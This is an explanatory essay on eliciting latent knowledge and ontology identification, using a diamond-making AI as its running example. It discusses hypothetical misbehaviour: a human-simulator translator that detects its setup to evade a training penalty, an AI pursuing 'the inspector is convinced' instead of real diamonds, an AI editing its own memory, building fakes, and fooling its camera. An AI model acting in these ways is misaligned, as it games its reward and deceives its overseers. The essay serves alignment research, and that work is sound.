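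The human simulator is an especially difficult problem for structural matching because it can match better than the correct concept. Many people believe that diamonds are unbreakable, though a hammer can shatter one. An AI that has learned a lot about both minerals and people may contain two concepts of diamond, one linked to shattering and one, inside its model of popular belief, that isn't. If engineers build their table of relations from ordinary people's judgements, the second concept fits the table better, so matching those judgements faithfully selects the wrong concept.

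Causal relations could help, since a diamond causes its image and not the reverse. Covering the lens removes the image but leaves the diamond, while replacing the diamond with a good fake leaves the image. The diamond and its image therefore have different positions in a causal diagram even when their correlations are almost the same. But using this difference requires being able to read the AI's causal links, and it doesn't rule out the copy of the human diagram inside the AI's model of people, which has similar links.

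Researchers have also tried to make training less likely to produce a human simulator. A simulator uses only what the sensors show, so it should work equally well with many prediction models, while a direct translator depends on the internals of one. Training could therefore penalise a translator that works with many models. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator first checks that it is connected to the expected model and answers inconsistently if it isn't. Two entrants in the contest proposed penalising translators that are easy to convert into ones that work with many models, but a simulator in a sufficiently obscure form would escape that penalty too.

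The essay *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that a solution must start by assuming that diamond is a natural concept for both the person and the AI. Otherwise, there may be no difference between a direct translator and a simulator that a person could recognise as natural. The assumption is plausible for diamond, since a model without the concept would have trouble predicting what scratches what, but it doesn't select the right translator alone. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl (2026) proves a negative result that holds "even if feedback is perfect during training". Correct answers alone can't decide between two translators that both give those answers.

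### A goal that uses a different item

Even if engineers found the right item, this would not show that the AI's goal used it. An AI could use an accurate concept of diamond for prediction while pursuing something else, just as a jeweller who knows exactly what diamonds are may care only about selling them.

Training can easily produce this result. Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever an inspector believes it has made a diamond. "Diamond" and "the inspector is convinced" predict the reward almost equally well, so training could connect the AI's behaviour to either. The AI would need to represent both anyway, because it has to predict stones and inspectors. Finding its concept of diamond therefore shows only that it could have a goal about diamonds.

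A test has to change the item and observe the effect. Engineers could alter item 803 so that the AI's forecast contained a fake instead of a diamond, while everything the inspector would see stayed the same. If the AI still chose the same plan, its goal would not depend on diamonds, at least in that case. This test relies on the AI's behaviour, so it goes beyond relational structure.

Engineers could also write the goal into the AI directly, with a formula that gives a plan a higher score when item 803 forecasts more diamond. They would then know which item the goal used. But if the formula rewarded whatever value item 803 had in the future, the AI could score well by changing its own memory. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge each plan by its present forecast of how much diamond would exist.

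A powerful search could still exploit errors in that forecast. If item 803 responds to diamonds in almost every situation but also to some arrangement of glass and magnets, a search through billions of plans may find that arrangement. The AI would then have a reason to build it instead of diamonds, even if the match was correct for every diamond in the training data.

### What counts as carbon after new physics

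The meaning of an item can also change when the AI learns something. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares this to a Christian who stops believing but still wants to help the poor, and has to find new grounds for doing so. Pärnpuu points out that programmers can usually handle such changes by hand today, because they control what a system learns. This becomes difficult when an AI discovers something nobody foresaw during its development.

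Pärnpuu argues that this is several problems of different difficulty. Many involve a change in the level of detail, as when physicists explained atoms by smaller particles. The change may be a simple reduction, in which the new theory explains each old category by its parts. One old category may instead have several kinds of underlying make-up, or the two theories may divide the world so differently that their categories don't correspond at all.

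Carbon illustrates the second of these. Before 1913, chemists didn't know about isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. Nearly 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, whose nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Almost all the rest is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, and a trace is carbon-14, which has eight.

An AI might start with a single item for carbon and later replace it with three, for carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. A one-to-one match would pair the old item with carbon-12, because most of the carbon the AI had seen was carbon-12. The goal would then count only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms. About 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would fail this test, since the probability that an atom and its four neighbours are all carbon-12 is 0.989⁵, or roughly 0.95. The AI would therefore have a reason to take existing diamonds apart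 and purify them.

A map that sends all three isotopes to the old item avoids this, and the old relations about bonding support it, since the isotopes form the same bonds. A crystal of carbon-14 is therefore diamond by its chemistry. But diamonds are also supposed to last, and half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which makes the crystal a poor candidate.

More data from before the discovery wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 diamonds count, because natural diamonds contain practically no carbon-14 and so the old structure has no relevant examples. Yudkowsky's definition settles it by stipulation, counting any nucleus with six protons, but he could write that definition only because he already knew about neutrons. Someone who wanted diamonds for a ring and someone who wanted them for a 10,000-year archive could reasonably choose different definitions.

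A worse outcome is possible if the AI can't change its basic categories. If engineers in 1910 had built a diamond maker that could consider only universes of indivisible atoms, it could not have adopted nuclear physics when experiments revealed nuclei. The simplest explanation open to it might have been that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, was simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the diamond maker's sensors. Its goal would then have referred to diamonds in the universe that contained the computer, and the diamond maker might have ignored the ones on Earth.

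Pärnpuu also considers goals that turn out to refer to nothing, such as an instruction to find a sister who doesn't exist. If a future theory contained nothing that corresponded to atoms, a goal about carbon bonds could also refer to nothing. De Blanc's method would still return its best-fitting map, but that map might not preserve what people had cared about.

### Checking a translation when nobody is bilingual

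Engineers who had matched diamond to item 803 would want to check the match, but nobody understands both the AI's internal language and the engineers' own. Paul Christiano described the same difficulty in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), with Klingon as the alien language. A language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon text, none of it paired with translations, and becomes fluent in both. It may then understand a Klingon sentence, but there is no obvious way to train it to tell us what the sentence means.

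The usual methods need someone who can judge the answers. A person who doesn't know Klingon can't say which of two English explanations of it is better. In debate, another method, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. But suppose one says that the Klingon word "qapla" means a great success and the other says a minor one. The evidence would be spread over many passages, each giving a weak hint, and the debaters could interpret a passage only if they agreed on its other words. They might also be unable to cite the evidence, just as a fluent speaker can't list the sentences from which they learned a word.

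Christiano thinks such situations will become common as AI systems acquire knowledge no human has. Hiring better experts wouldn't help then. Companies might have to choose between trusting an AI's intuition about a business plan and falling behind competitors that trust theirs.

Christiano's tentative solution is to train a second model, a helper, that explains Klingon phrases in English:

1. Show a person part of a Klingon text and let them consult the helper.
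2. Ask the person to predict the next Klingon word.
3. Adjust the helper so that these predictions improve.
4. Let the person use the trained helper to judge proposed translations, and train a translator on those judgements.

A reader objected that a helper could produce good predictions without honest explanations. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could reveal the word or invent a story about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. Christiano had already conceded that the scheme depends on favouring the right kind of helper, since otherwise the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model.

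Another reader suggested having two AI systems each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and asking a judge which is more useful for a randomly chosen passage. Someone replied that repeating this throughout training would be very expensive, and that a person with a dictionary is still a mediocre translator. The best measure of usefulness would probably be how well the judge could predict the next word, which leads back to the helper.

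One participant defended prediction as a check, because a person with the wrong meanings should predict the wrong words. This check would probably expose a helper that confused diamond with water, but it would be much less likely to expose one that confused diamond with whatever looks like diamond, because the two meanings lead to the same predictions in almost every text.

An experiment with languages invented by AI systems is a real case with no bilingual speakers. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained one program to describe a photograph in six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and another to pick out the photograph from a set of ten. The second program chose correctly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were. The researchers then trained a translator on the recorded messages and a separate set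 of English captions, without indicating which message went with which caption.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. The averages were between 6 and 9, compared with 0.07 for messages from programs that communicated at random. The translations usually conveyed the main objects in a picture but missed finer details.

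People had also supplied outside help. The captions described photographs from the same collection, and the programs began with a vision network trained on other photographs. Levy and colleagues measured success using the captions of the pictures that the messages described. An engineer examining an AI's private concepts would have no such captions, and GeoWarP cannot detect its own bad translations.

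Fluent, consistent output is some evidence that a translation is right, but Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who both find their conversation perfectly natural even though their translator is faulty. If the translated texts have the same statistics as real ones, someone can even predict what will come next when the translations are wrong.

*On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a stricter check called ShufflEval. A program translates each segment of a text without seeing the others. A language model then judges whether the translated segments make more sense in their original order or shuffled. If the translations are made up, each segment may sound fine, but the original order should be no more coherent than a random one.

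They tested 15 language models as translators on Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text, including Santali and Tulu. Across individual articles, the shuffle score correlated at 0.54 with a score based on the English version of the article. When they averaged over articles to compare the 15 translators, the correlation was 0.96, so the check is much better at ranking translators than at judging a single text. In ten artificial languages GPT-5 designed to be unlike human ones, the correlation was 0.78, although the translators had received a full definition of each language.

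It can also score a good translation too low or a bad one too high. A perfect translation of cows repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" would score no better than chance, because the order of the segments hardly matters. A translator that could translate only numbers could get a perfect score if the segments began with consecutive numbers. A translator that wrote "cubic zirconia" for "diamond" throughout would still keep most texts in a sensible order, because it would make the same mistake in every segment.

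Paradise and colleagues also compare passive observation with experiments, such as playing recorded sounds to animals. If an experiment costs 2,400 times as much as an observation, they calculate that a program with a quarter of the budget, spent only on observations, would do at most about 0.05 worse on an error scale from 0 to 1. That favours observation while translations are still rough. They list cases where experiments may be especially valuable, including fine distinctions, unfamiliar content and questions about what would happen if things were different. Engineers working on an AI that makes diamonds would face all three, since they would have to separate diamond from close imitations, judge crystals that nobody has made, and find out what the AI would do if it could fool the camera.
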